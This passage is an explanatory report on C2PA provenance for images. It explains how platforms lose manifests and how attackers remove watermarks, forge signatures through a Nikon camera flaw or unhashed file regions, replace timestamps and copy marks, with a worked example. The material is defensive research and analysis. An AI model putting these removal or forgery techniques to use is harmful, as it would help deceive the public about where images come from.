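The software can also correct the errors first and then look up only the exact number that results. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that TrustMark's decoder falsely detected a watermark in at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of the unmarked images, depending on the variant. This happens because a random string of bits is sometimes close enough to a valid one for the correction to succeed. The decoder alone is therefore a poor test of whether a picture has a watermark. But if these accidental numbers are spread evenly and a billion of the 2.3 quintillion identifiers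 are in use, an exact lookup will find a manifest for only one in 2.3 billion of them.

All these calculations assume that bits read from unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses. The benchmark supports this but cannot prove it. For the 100-bit marks, the closest match in 17,000 comparisons with unrelated identifiers agreed on 71 bits, about what coin tosses would give. But all the comparisons used the same 85 images. If a decoder tends to read the same bits from every picture of a clear blue sky, a large store will get more false matches than the formula predicts.

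### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA calls a link by watermark or fingerprint a soft binding. If the city wants people to be able to find its manifest from a bare copy of the photograph, its software does some extra work before publication:

1. It hides a new identifier in the picture.
2. It adds a soft-binding assertion with the identifier and the name of the watermarking method, then hashes the file and signs the claim as usual.
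3. It sends a copy of the manifest to an online store.

Later a reader finds the photograph on a social network that has stripped the metadata. The reader's software extracts the identifier and sends it to the store with the name of the method. Under C2PA's lookup rules, the store can return several possible manifests, up to ten unless the software asks for a different number. The software fetches the manifest and checks the city's signature on the claim.

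The hard binding will normally fail, because the network has also recompressed the picture. The signature still proves that the signer made the record, but only the watermark connects the record to the copy on the reader's screen. C2PA does not allow a soft binding to replace a hard one, because a watermark can survive an edit that changes what the picture shows. If someone paints a stranded bus into the city's flood photograph, the edit affects only a small part of the picture, so the watermark probably remains readable and leads to the city's genuine manifest. A carelessly designed app might then present the edited picture as the city's.

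The reader needs to compare the copy with the original. The thumbnail in the manifest may be enough to check something as large as a bus, but a link to the full picture on the city's website would be better. The lookup helps with this comparison mainly by leading the reader to the original.

The watermark is also useful when the file has the wrong manifest. Someone who wants credit for the city's photograph could replace its manifest with a new one signed in his own name, and the new manifest would be valid. But if he left the watermark in place, the reader's software could use it to retrieve the city's manifest and show that the two disagree. If both manifests have trusted timestamps, those would help to establish which came first. Someone who can replace or copy watermarks can make this check give the wrong result too.

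### Using fingerprints

A store can also search for a picture by its fingerprint. This needs no change to the picture, so the city can register photographs it published years ago, and removing the watermark does not remove the fingerprint. But every search compares the picture with everything in the store, and similar pictures cause mistakes.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested how well different methods match altered copies to their registered originals, using 98,985 registered images, mostly product photos. They set each method to falsely match an unregistered picture to a registered one once in 10 million comparisons. At that setting, the most accurate method found the original for 75.5% of the altered copies, which included rotated, tightly cropped and captioned images. That method was trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use, and the best method without that restriction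 found 65.0%.

At one mistake in 10 million comparisons, a store of this size would produce about one false match for every hundred unregistered pictures checked against it. In a store of a billion images, each unregistered picture would get about a hundred false matches. Near-identical product photographs accounted for most of the false matches in the test. News photographs could cause the same problem, since photographers often stand side by side and take almost the same picture.

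Fingerprints are easier to use as a second check on a watermark. C2PA suggests storing the picture's fingerprint in the manifest and, once the watermark has led to a match, comparing it with the copy's fingerprint. The software then makes only one comparison, so it can accept a much looser match. Even if the fingerprint check wrongly accepted one picture in a thousand, it would cut the rate of false matches in the earlier example from 43% to about one picture in 1,800, assuming that the two kinds of error are unrelated. The same check makes it harder to move a watermark from one picture to another. It won't expose the painted bus, because fingerprint software is designed to ignore small differences.

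Watermarks and fingerprints often fail on different copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues put watermarked images through the same alterations and found that at least one of the two methods worked on 69% of them. A publisher who used both would still have lost track of almost a third of these copies, though the test included harsher changes than most platforms make.

Publishers should compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that in 62% of the images, the watermark changed the ISCC, a standard fingerprint, so much that the marked image no longer matched the original. The watermark was too faint for most people to notice, but the fingerprint is short, so a few changed bits were enough to prevent a match.

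### Who runs the store

There is no central store for all C2PA manifests. C2PA expects news organisations, sellers of watermarking software and others to run their own stores, and the reader's software to query the right ones. A company can also keep a private store for recovering manifests that older software in its production process has removed from pictures. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes one working service, which takes an identifier from a TrustMark watermark and finds the matching manifest in Adobe's store.

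A reader who finds a bare picture doesn't know whose watermark it might contain. C2PA's public list of methods included 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints in September 2026, by Kazempourradi and colleagues' count. A browser would need 44 detectors to recognise every watermark on the list, and their owners might not make them all available. Running more detectors would also raise the chance of a false alarm. C2PA describes a shared directory that records which store holds the manifest for a given watermark, but the reader's software still has to extract the identifier from the picture before it can use the directory.

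The operator of a store cannot alter a manifest without breaking its signature, but can refuse to return it, return a different valid manifest, or close the service. In each case, the identifier in the picture no longer leads the reader to the right manifest. The operator can also see which pictures people look up, and receives the whole picture if the reader's software uploads it for the store to detect the identifier. A city that wants its pictures to remain checkable for years should keep its own copies of the manifests and place them in more than one store.

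## How proof of origin gets lost or removed

Proof of origin often disappears without anyone trying to remove it. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) describes C2PA metadata as removable by design. Pictures pass through many programs that have legitimate reasons to drop metadata. Forcing these programs to keep it could cause compatibility problems and give users less control.

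### One photograph on its way through a social network

Suppose the city signs its flood photograph, hides an identifier in it as a watermark and puts it on its website. A reader saves the picture and posts it on a social network. A second reader downloads it from there, and a third takes a screenshot and posts that. The table shows what usually survives.

| Step | Signed manifest | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
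| The website makes smaller copies | Valid only if the city signs each copy | Usually readable |
| A reader saves the picture | Depends on how the reader saves it | Usually readable |
| Upload to the network | Most platforms delete it | Unaffected until the platform processes the picture |
| Resizing and recompression | If it is still there, the hash no longer matches | Readable with a robust method |
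| Download from the network | Gone, though the platform may add a record of its own | As after recompression |
| Screenshot | Gone | Often readable if the picture is large and complete |
| Repost | Nothing left to lose | Weaker after another round of compression |

The city can lose the manifest before the picture leaves its own website. Many sites deliver pictures through a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers that keep copies close to readers and may re-encode them to save data. IPTC advises publishers to sign every size of a picture and to set the CDN to keep metadata, which most CDNs allow.

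Readers can lose the manifest just as easily. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The site's download button kept the manifest, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without it. A tester for the news site Indicator also lost an AI video's metadata just by saving the video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere.

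LinkedIn reads the manifest of an uploaded picture and shows a "cr" icon that leads to the signer's name. But according to IPTC, the copy on the page no longer contains the manifest, so readers can't use their own software to check what LinkedIn found.

Whether a watermark survives depends on the method and the kind of damage. *Where Does the Watermark Hide?* (2026) reports results for seven methods. After JPEG compression, a trained method called StegaStamp had one wrong bit in 10,000, while the older DwtDct had 40% wrong, close to the 50% that guessing would give. SSL Watermarking had 3% wrong after compression but did no better than guessing after random noise. A publisher therefore needs to test a watermark against the processing its pictures will go through.

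A screenshot also shrinks the picture to the size of the screen. If a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels appears 1,000 pixels wide, only a sixteenth of its pixels remain. For the simple method described earlier, with 40,000 pixels for each bit, this would raise the bit error rate from about 0.003% to 16%, even if shrinking did not otherwise weaken the mark. Trained methods can do much better if their training included such shrinking.

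### Tests of the platforms

Social networks were removing metadata before C2PA existed. IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* reports a repeat of a 2013 survey, in which ten of 15 sites removed at least some metadata from downloaded pictures. Photographers cared because the metadata named them as the owners.

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora and confirmed that it contained a signed record naming OpenAI (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). They posted it on eight major platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record, and none gave users another way to see it. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. A Google spokesperson replied that adoption would take time. The test used only one video, but several of the companies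 had publicly promised to use the standard.

In July, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with 17 images and videos from ten AI tools. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signs of their origin. The researchers posted the files, downloaded those they could and checked them again.

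Most of the original signs were gone. Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect some, which probably means that invisible watermarks survived where metadata did not. TikTok consistently added a signed record of its own AI label to the downloaded files, but this would not have helped the city because the record describes TikTok's label, not the original publisher. Some YouTube files contained C2PA data. The test covered only the kinds of download that the platforms allowed and did not include ordinary photographs.

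### How rare manifests are in the news

Most images on news websites have no manifest for a platform to lose. IPTC regularly collects images from these sites and checks them for manifests. By 1 July 2026, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had one, up from 0.09% on 19 May.

Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid. One of the other two had a good signature, but the image no longer matched its hash, which typically means a CDN has re-encoded the picture. The other had an expired certificate, a problem a trusted timestamp would probably have prevented.

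Even 0.22% overstates the news industry's use of signed images. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, which were presumably made or edited with AI, and Adobe and the design service Canva had signed the other five. None of the certificates belonged to a newspaper or broadcaster.

The crawl cannot show how many of the other 6,830 images once had a manifest. Most of them probably never had one, because few cameras sign pictures by default. The blogger Goedecke writes in *C2PA only works if everything is signed* that Google's Pixel 10 is the only phone that does. He also cites figures from the image-analysis site FotoForensics, which processes 900,000 images a year and finds signed records in about 600 of them, or 0.07%. Nearly all of those 600 are AI-generated.

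### Why platforms discard the record

Platforms seldom explain why they remove manifests. Most of the companies in the Post's test did not reply or declined to comment on the record, so the usual explanations come from outsiders.

One reason for removing manifests is the cost of storing and sending them. Goedecke estimates that C2PA adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. At 100 kilobytes each, the manifests for a billion pictures would take 100 terabytes. The city's 20-kilobyte manifest would add less than 1% to its original three-megabyte photograph, but 10% to a copy that a platform had compressed to 200 kilobytes. A platform could store the manifest separately and send it only to readers who ask for it. It would still pay for storage, but most readers would download nothing extra.

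Privacy is a better reason for platforms to delete metadata. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker's distributors require her to use C2PA software, and she gave it her name, e-mail address and country when she installed it. She later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. A platform that deletes all metadata protects people like her, even if they have forgotten what their software recorded. But it also deletes the city's name, which the city wants everyone to see. Letting users choose whether to keep the signed record would suit both the filmmaker and the city.

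A platform that resizes a picture would need to do more than keep the original manifest. It would have to sign a new one for its own copy, as an editing program does. TikTok's signed labels suggest that a large platform can do this. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, blames a lack of will, saying in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* that the companies have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow.

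Goedecke expects that platforms will preserve provenance data only if regulation makes them. California has passed a law that will require large platforms to show users information about whether content is AI-generated or altered. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let users download the complete manifest or open it in other tools, so they can see where someone edited a picture.

### Removing a watermark on purpose

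Anyone can delete a manifest, and people often have good reasons to. IPTC advises news publishers to strip all C2PA metadata before publication and add a new manifest with only the details they are willing to vouch for. This protects sources until more tools can safely remove individual details. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that only treating all unsigned content as suspect could deter dishonest removal, so honest people would have to sign their content too.

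Removing a watermark is harder because the mark is part of the picture. Researchers have tried three approaches. Distortion attacks change the pixels directly, with anything from blurring to calculated adjustments. Regeneration attacks use a generative AI model to redraw the picture, which preserves what people see but loses much of the faint pattern that carries the mark. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly submits altered versions to a public detector and uses the results to find one that it doesn't flag as watermarked.

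A competition at NeurIPS 2024, a large AI conference, measured how well attacks can remove watermarks from images. It had two tracks, each with 300 watermarked images, and told teams which watermarking methods had been used in only one of them. The organisers set the detectors to wrongly flag only one unmarked image in a thousand. They scored each attack on how detectable the watermarks still were and how much it damaged the images.

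*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that won both tracks. When the team knew the watermarking methods, detectors still found the mark in about 11 of the 300 images. When it did not, they found the mark in 13, a removal rate of 95.7%. Keeping the methods secret therefore made almost no difference. The runners-up left about 15 and 19 marks, so the result did not depend on one exceptional team. However, teams could have their results scored up to five times a day, and a real attacker may get no such feedback.

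The winners described the loss of quality as negligible. For images marked with StegaStamp, their published figures correspond to a typical change of about ten brightness levels per pixel, against one or two for the watermarks compared earlier. People may not notice the larger change if it is mostly a slight shift in colour, but it would matter for a medical image or a photograph used as evidence. The first version of their attack removed more marks but did more damage to colour and contrast. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes the fifth-placed entry, which removed StegaStamp marks from all 150 of its test images.

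Attackers may not need special software to remove watermarks. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that general models for altering pictures outperformed a specialised removal tool, with little effect on image quality. If so, improvements in ordinary AI image editing also help attackers.

*MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that uses neither the detector nor any knowledge of the watermarking method. Across nine methods, it reduced the share of correctly read bits to 53% on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so an identifier would be unreadable. A faster version takes half a second per image and needs about six gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. The attack also removed Google's SynthID mark from all 20 images tested. With so few images, the result is also compatible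 with a true success rate of about 86%, which would still be far too high for a mark meant to resist attackers.

### Can any watermark resist removal?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly reducing the quality of the content. They proved that strong watermarks for AI generators are impossible under two assumptions, even if the key and the detector are secret:

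- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is as good as the one he started with.
- He can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Enough of these changes can lead from one good output to practically any other.

An attacker can remove a watermark by making random changes to the output and keeping only those that preserve its quality. After enough rounds, the result is effectively a random good output, unrelated to the marked one he started with. Most good outputs are unmarked, because a usable detector must rarely flag content that the generator did not produce. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of such content, the final output will escape detection about 99% of the time. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed the watermarks of three text methods and two image methods with only minor loss of quality.

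The proof does not require the attacker to preserve the meaning. Someone who asks an AI generator for a picture of a flooded bridge may be equally satisfied with a different picture of one. But the city's photograph shows a particular bridge on a particular day, and an attacker who wants to misuse it as evidence has to keep the bridge the same.

For an author's mark, "quality" would have to mean that people still take the picture for the same photograph. Some unmarked pictures meet this condition, such as the original that the city marked. The first assumption then holds easily, because the attacker can compare each version with the picture he has. The second is less certain, because random changes small enough to keep every detail in place might never alter the picture enough to erase a mark built to survive small changes.

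The theorem therefore does not settle the city's case. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate impossibility proof, by Zhao and others, for marks that change an existing picture only by a limited amount, which is closer to what the city does. In practice, the experiments matter more than either proof, because the attacks in the competition and in *MarkNull* kept the pictures nearly the same and so would threaten an author's mark too.

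### How defenders respond

Companies can make query attacks harder by restricting access to the detector. *SynthID-Image* describes letting only the company or trusted partners use it. Young and colleagues, who call query attacks "oracle attacks", want extra safeguards before a detector becomes public. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's detector was public when the Post ran its test in October 2025, but by September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues could use free checking tools from both companies.

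The city can hardly keep its detector secret, because it wants strangers to check its pictures. Adobe has published the design of TrustMark, so anyone can build a reader for it. But IPTC warns that anyone can reverse an open watermark like this, and recommends it only for protection against accidental loss. Keeping the detector secret doesn't protect against attacks like the one in *MarkNull*, which don't use it.

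Young and colleagues also suggest using several watermarks or unique keys. With separate keys, an attacker who works out one key cannot use it against every picture. Adding more marks helps less. If an attack removed each mark 95.7% of the time and the results were independent, it would remove both of two marks 92% of the time, and the city would need 16 marks to have an even chance of keeping at least one. The results probably aren't independent, because redrawing a picture affects every mark in it.

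Adding a new watermark to an image can also erase an old one, as *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found when it tested 48 combinations of methods. This could happen by accident when a news agency watermarks a photograph and a newspaper then adds its own watermark.

A more promising defence is to look for traces of the removal itself. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained detectors to recognise pictures processed by six removal methods. Ateniese also co-wrote *Watermarks in the Sand*. With a target false-alarm rate of 1% on clean pictures, each detector caught at least 99% of its method's outputs. In a separate test of five methods, only one of 750 pictures lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped detection.

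These detectors were trained on examples from the removal method they were tested on, and the study does not show that they would detect a new method. False alarms are also a problem on a large platform. Suppose one picture in a thousand has gone through a removal tool. Among a million pictures, the detector would correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about one in 11 flagged pictures would have gone through such a tool. Goonatilake and Ateniese also proved that removal without traces is possible under idealised conditions. For the city, a trace would show that somebody had processed the photograph, but not that the photograph was the city's.

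Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weaker watermarks, such as making misuse harder and tracing exact copies. The added difficulty may not deter people for long, because one skilled person can build a removal tool that thousands of others use. The Post found online services that removed Sora's visible watermark soon after the app's release. But most people who repost a picture have no reason to attack its watermark. If the city mainly wants to reconnect copies shared in good faith with its signed record, a mark that survives ordinary compression is useful even if an expert could remove it.

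### What the remover gains

An attacker who removes both the manifest and the watermark leaves the city's photograph with no proof of origin, like most pictures online. He can then give it a false date or caption, and readers will have more trouble finding the original. The city still has its signed file and can publish it for comparison. A fingerprint search may also find the original, because the attacker had to keep the picture looking much the same.

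Removing a mark helps a forger more when the mark identifies AI-generated content than when it is a signature showing where a post came from. A fake photograph that has lost its AI mark can pass for an ordinary one, which may be all the forger wanted. But someone who invents a statement by the city's mayor has no signature to remove, and stripping signatures from the city's genuine posts would not give him one. To pass the fake off as signed, he needs the city's key or some way to mislead the software or the person checking the post.

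## How proof of origin is forged or made to mislead

A forger can get a valid signature on a false picture without breaking the cryptography. He can feed the picture to a genuine signing device, change a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover, or rely on checking software that skips a step. He can also copy a watermark, or obtain a truthful record that most readers will misunderstand. Other methods include hijacking accounts, using lookalike names and assembling posts from genuine parts.

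### A camera that signed an AI image

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs with a C2PA manifest. About a week later, Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) included a report by the photographer Adam Horshack, who had got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. The Z6 III can blend several exposures into one picture, and it accepts an existing file from the memory card as the first exposure. Horshack used a file from a second Z6 III that had no signing certificate, then took the other exposure with the lens cap on. The black frame did not change the imported picture, so the camera produced a copy of it and signed the copy as a photograph it had taken.

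Horshack's imported picture was only a photograph of a graphic he had made. A few weeks later he converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's file format, and the camera signed that too. This forgery was more serious because the picture was a direct digital copy. Anyone can point a signing camera at a screen, but the photograph may show glare or the screen's pixels.

Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates. Owners who did not connect their cameras to Nikon's service could keep signing pictures. Validators could have rejected these pictures, but by default they did not check whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack forced the check, his images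 failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make the check standard.

The signing service was still off a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The camera's October 2026 firmware update fixed several faults, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) does not mention C2PA.

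### Protected keys that sign the wrong data

Horshack got the camera to sign the wrong data without extracting its private key. This weakness is not limited to cameras. Young and colleagues point out that the owner of an ordinary computer can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Special hardware can keep the key from being copied but can do little to stop an unauthorised program from using the key.

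Some argue that phones are easier to protect, because the operating system can report whether someone has tampered with it. The Pixel Camera app on Google's phones holds the highest security level that C2PA currently awards. Even so, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image that a public validator identified as an unedited photograph from that app. YouTube also labelled one of Buchanan's videos "captured with a camera", although no camera had captured it.

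Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, a signing certificate can show how secure the signing device or program is. Validators could use this to warn readers about weak devices, but such a warning would not have appeared on Buchanan's image.

Young and colleagues consider signing on a well-run server much safer, because the administrators want the service to work properly. For the city in the earlier examples, this would protect the claim that the city published a photograph, but not the claim that a camera took it, because the server has only the file it receives.

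### The security analysis of C2PA

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) is the most thorough outside examination of C2PA. It covers version 2.2 of the standard, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance program, through which C2PA certifies products. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Krawetz runs the image-analysis site FotoForensics, and another member works at the US National Security Agency.

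The formal analysis of the core protocols used a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. It takes a description of the messages the participants exchange and searches for all the essentially different ways the exchange can run when an attacker can intercept, alter and replay messages but cannot break the cryptography. If the signer and the validator end one of these runs with different values for a piece of data, the protocol does not protect that data.

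Golaszewski and colleagues found two security goals in C2PA's specifications and added three that they consider essential for any such system. They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five.

| Goal | Who set it | What it requires | A reason it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Validators detect tampering with the manifest | A validator may accept a key that the owner has reported stolen |
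| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Validators detect changes to the bytes that the hash covers | The same |
| Timestamp agreement | The researchers | Signer and validator agree on the timestamp | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
| Validator consistency | The researchers | Validators with the same version and trust lists reach the same result | Certified validators contradict each other |
| Strong file integrity | The researchers | Validators detect a change to any byte of the file | The hash leaves some bytes out |

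The overall verdict sounds worse than the formal analysis alone. UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the announcement of a talk on the same work in February, reported that signer and validator agree on the statements in a manifest, though not on the timestamp. It also reported that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making tampering with those statements detectable. C2PA fails to meet its own two goals in the April version because validators don't have to check for revoked certificates, so a forger with a compromised key can sign anything. Someone without such a key still cannot change the city's signed statements without being detected.

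### Dates that change after signing

A C2PA timestamp covers the signature, so the software has to obtain it after signing, and the signed data contains no reference to it. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues did this with a test image, and validators displayed the new date without a warning that it might not be the original. Some certified validators may accept a file with conflicting timestamps.

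If the city signed its flood photograph on 3 March and an attacker replaces the signature's timestamp with one obtained in May, the photograph will seem to date from May. The attacker can then accuse the city of producing its evidence after the flood. This method can't make a picture look older, because an honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time. The city can refute the accusation if it has kept a file with the March timestamp. Deleting the timestamp may do more damage, because the genuine photograph could then fail the check once the city's certificate expires.

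Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting timestamped statements into the signed part of the manifest, where nobody can exchange them unnoticed.

### Changes outside the hash

C2PA allows signers to leave parts of a file out of the hash so that someone can later remove private details such as the location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the GPS location of its photographs in one of these unprotected parts. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the location in one photograph with a false one. The signature remained valid, and a certified validator called Proofmode Verify displayed the false location. They propose a different method for removing private details, which uses additional signatures.

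A dishonest signer can exploit the same rule to change the picture itself. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) published a photograph of a lottery ticket showing the winning numbers, with a trusted timestamp from hours before the draw. He had photographed a real ticket and signed the file before the draw, so the timestamp was genuine. But he had left the picture out of the hash, so he could change the numbers after the draw without invalidating the signature. None of the verification tools he could find reported anything unusual.

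This trick undermines the signer's own claim to have had a picture by a certain date, which is what the timestamp should prove, but it does not work on somebody else's properly signed photograph. The standard cannot ban all gaps in the hash, because some file formats need them. A PNG image, for example, contains checksums that change when software inserts the manifest. Buchanan therefore wants the standard to list which parts of each file format a signer may leave out of the hash, and to require validators to enforce the list.

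### Revoked certificates and contradictory results

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. If a reader's software asks the issuer about a certificate, the issuer learns that someone is examining a picture signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather have the software download a complete list of revoked certificates, which reveals much less, but C2PA's specifications forbid such lists.

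The privacy argument for skipping the revocation query is also weaker for some of the tools people use. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) summarises the study's finding that websites that check uploaded files receive the whole picture, its metadata, the reader's internet address and the time of the check. Skipping the query on these sites therefore does very little to protect the reader's privacy.

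Without the query, a checking tool can miss a revoked certificate, as happened with Horshack's pug. Golaszewski and colleagues say that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another certified validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation, so even Verifieddit's users were not told why the signature was invalid.

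C2PA lets a signature stay valid after its certificate is revoked if the certificate was good at the time of signing. This makes sense when a thief steals a key on a known day. But Nikon's camera had its flaw from the first day of the service, so a rule that trusts every signature made before the revocation would also accept the forgeries. Issuers therefore need to be able to revoke a certificate from the date it was issued.

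Validators also gave conflicting results on whether AI had generated an image. The researchers blame missing version numbers in manifests, overly loose rules for validators, and a certification process that relies largely on what companies report about their own products.

Other pictures fail verification even though nobody has tampered with them. An image that the Arizona Secretary of State's office signed in a C2PA trial passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file was identical. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months. If an office relies on signatures to refute fakes, its genuine pictures could be rejected too.

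### What C2PA has changed

The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The current version, 2.5, still lets signers leave parts of a file out of the hash.

Microsoft helped found C2PA, so Young and colleagues' study gives a member's view, though it was published three months before the April analysis. They describe the conformance program as a foundation for reliable checking because it sets security levels and controls how certificates are issued and revoked. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the program defines no security requirements for validators and does not examine products or their source code. Both descriptions can be true, because the security levels apply to products that sign. But the failures with Horshack's image occurred during checking,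 where the program has the fewest requirements.

Young and colleagues also want C2PA to encourage continuous attempts to break its specifications and products. C2PA publishes a list of threats and countermeasures, but the list gives no estimate of how likely each threat is.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That advice seems right for dates, locations and claims that a camera took a picture. It seems too strict for the simpler question of whether the city signed a file, provided the reader has the original file, knows the city's certificate and uses a validator that checks for revocation. Checking for revocation by default would be the easiest improvement, because the software already contains the code for it.

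### Copying a watermark

A watermark is easier to forge than a signature because the detector cannot identify who added it. If the marking software is public, a forger can read the identifier in the city's flood photograph and write it into a fake. The detector should read the forged mark as reliably as a genuine one, because the same software produces both.

Keeping the software secret makes forgery harder, but a forger may be able to copy a mark without understanding it. In the earlier example of eight grey pixels, the forger has the city's marked patch but knows neither the secret signs nor the original. He subtracts 100, roughly the patch's average brightness, from each pixel and adds the remainders to a plain dark patch in his own picture.

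| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sign | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | − | |
| City's marked patch | 103 | 98 | 105 | 98 | 97 | 102 | 103 | 98 | 2.75 |
| After subtracting 100 | 3 | −2 | 5 | −2 | −3 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 2.75 |
| Forger's plain patch | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| With the copied mark | 63 | 58 | 65 | 58 | 57 | 62 | 63 | 58 | 2.75 |

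The detector gets 2.75 from the forged patch, exactly as from the genuine one, and reads the same hidden 1.

Real photographs have more detail than this patch, so the forger needs a filter to separate the mark from the picture. Some of the city's picture will remain in what he copies and may show up as noise in the fake. If many pictures carry the same mark, he can reduce this noise by filtering each picture and averaging the results. Averaging preserves the mark but divides the strength of the leftover detail by the square root of the number of pictures. If the detail is five brightness levels strong and the mark one level, averaging 100 pictures reduces the detail to half a level. A fixed mark meaning "made with this AI tool" is therefore easier to copy this way than the city's marks, which contain a new number for each picture.

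The trained watermark encoders now in use can adapt their pattern to each picture, so a pattern copied from one picture may not fit another. Young and colleagues say that moving a watermark between pictures is difficult but not impossible, especially with machine learning, and do not quantify the risk. Publishers should assume that a determined forger can do it.

### Tying the mark to its picture

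A forged watermark on a false flood photograph can lead readers to the city's genuine manifest. That manifest contains a signed hash of the genuine file, which does not match the fake's. Young and colleagues therefore place high confidence in a watermark only if it leads to a manifest whose hash matches the file being checked. They examined 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 deserved high confidence, and all 20 included a matching hash.

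But the hash also fails for a legitimate copy that a social network has recompressed. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker ones to trained investigators. A reader who finds a recompressed copy of the city's photograph would then see no result, although the watermark is genuine and leads to the right record. This is a serious drawback for a publisher whose pictures circulate mainly on social networks.

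A signed manifest can store a fingerprint of the image, which a recompressed copy will usually still match. But Young and colleagues warn that an attacker can adjust the pixels of one picture until its fingerprint matches another's. Longer fingerprints make this harder.

If someone forges a plain AI mark that links to no record on a genuine photograph, there is no signed hash or fingerprint to show that the mark does not belong there.

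### A valid manifest that contradicts the watermark

An image's manifest and watermark can both pass their own checks and still contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* tested this with 500 images from Stable Diffusion XL, an open AI image generator. The researchers prepared four sets of the images. One had no watermark or manifest. The other three had a Pixel Seal watermark as a sign of AI origin, and of these, one had no manifest, one had an honest manifest and one had a misleading manifest.

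The honest manifest recorded that an AI model had created the image, while the misleading one recorded that a photo editor had edited it and left out the field that describes how the image originated. According to the study, C2PA permits this omission, so the researchers did not have to break or forge anything.

The researchers submitted one of the images to the public Content Credentials Verify site. The site reported an AI-generated image when the manifest was honest, but an edited image, with no mention of AI, when it was misleading. Its only warning was that the issuer was unknown, because the researchers had signed with their own certificate. A signature from an approved editing program would not have triggered that warning.

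The proposed remedy is to run both checks and compare the results:

| Valid manifest? | AI watermark? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence either way |
| No | Yes | Sign of AI origin, but no record |
| Yes | No | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The two agree |
| Yes, but it does not disclose AI | Yes | Contradiction |

To see whether the contradiction would survive ordinary processing, the researchers also compressed the marked images, cropped them or simulated a screenshot before adding the misleading manifest. The combined check correctly classified all 3,500 test images. It counted a watermark as present if at least 75% of the bits were right. Unmarked images averaged 50%, and the lowest score for a marked image was 90%.

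The perfect score depended on knowing which watermark to look for, information a public checking service would not have. The study used one robust watermark and no camera photographs. If an attacker removes the watermark before signing, there is also no watermark left to contradict the manifest.

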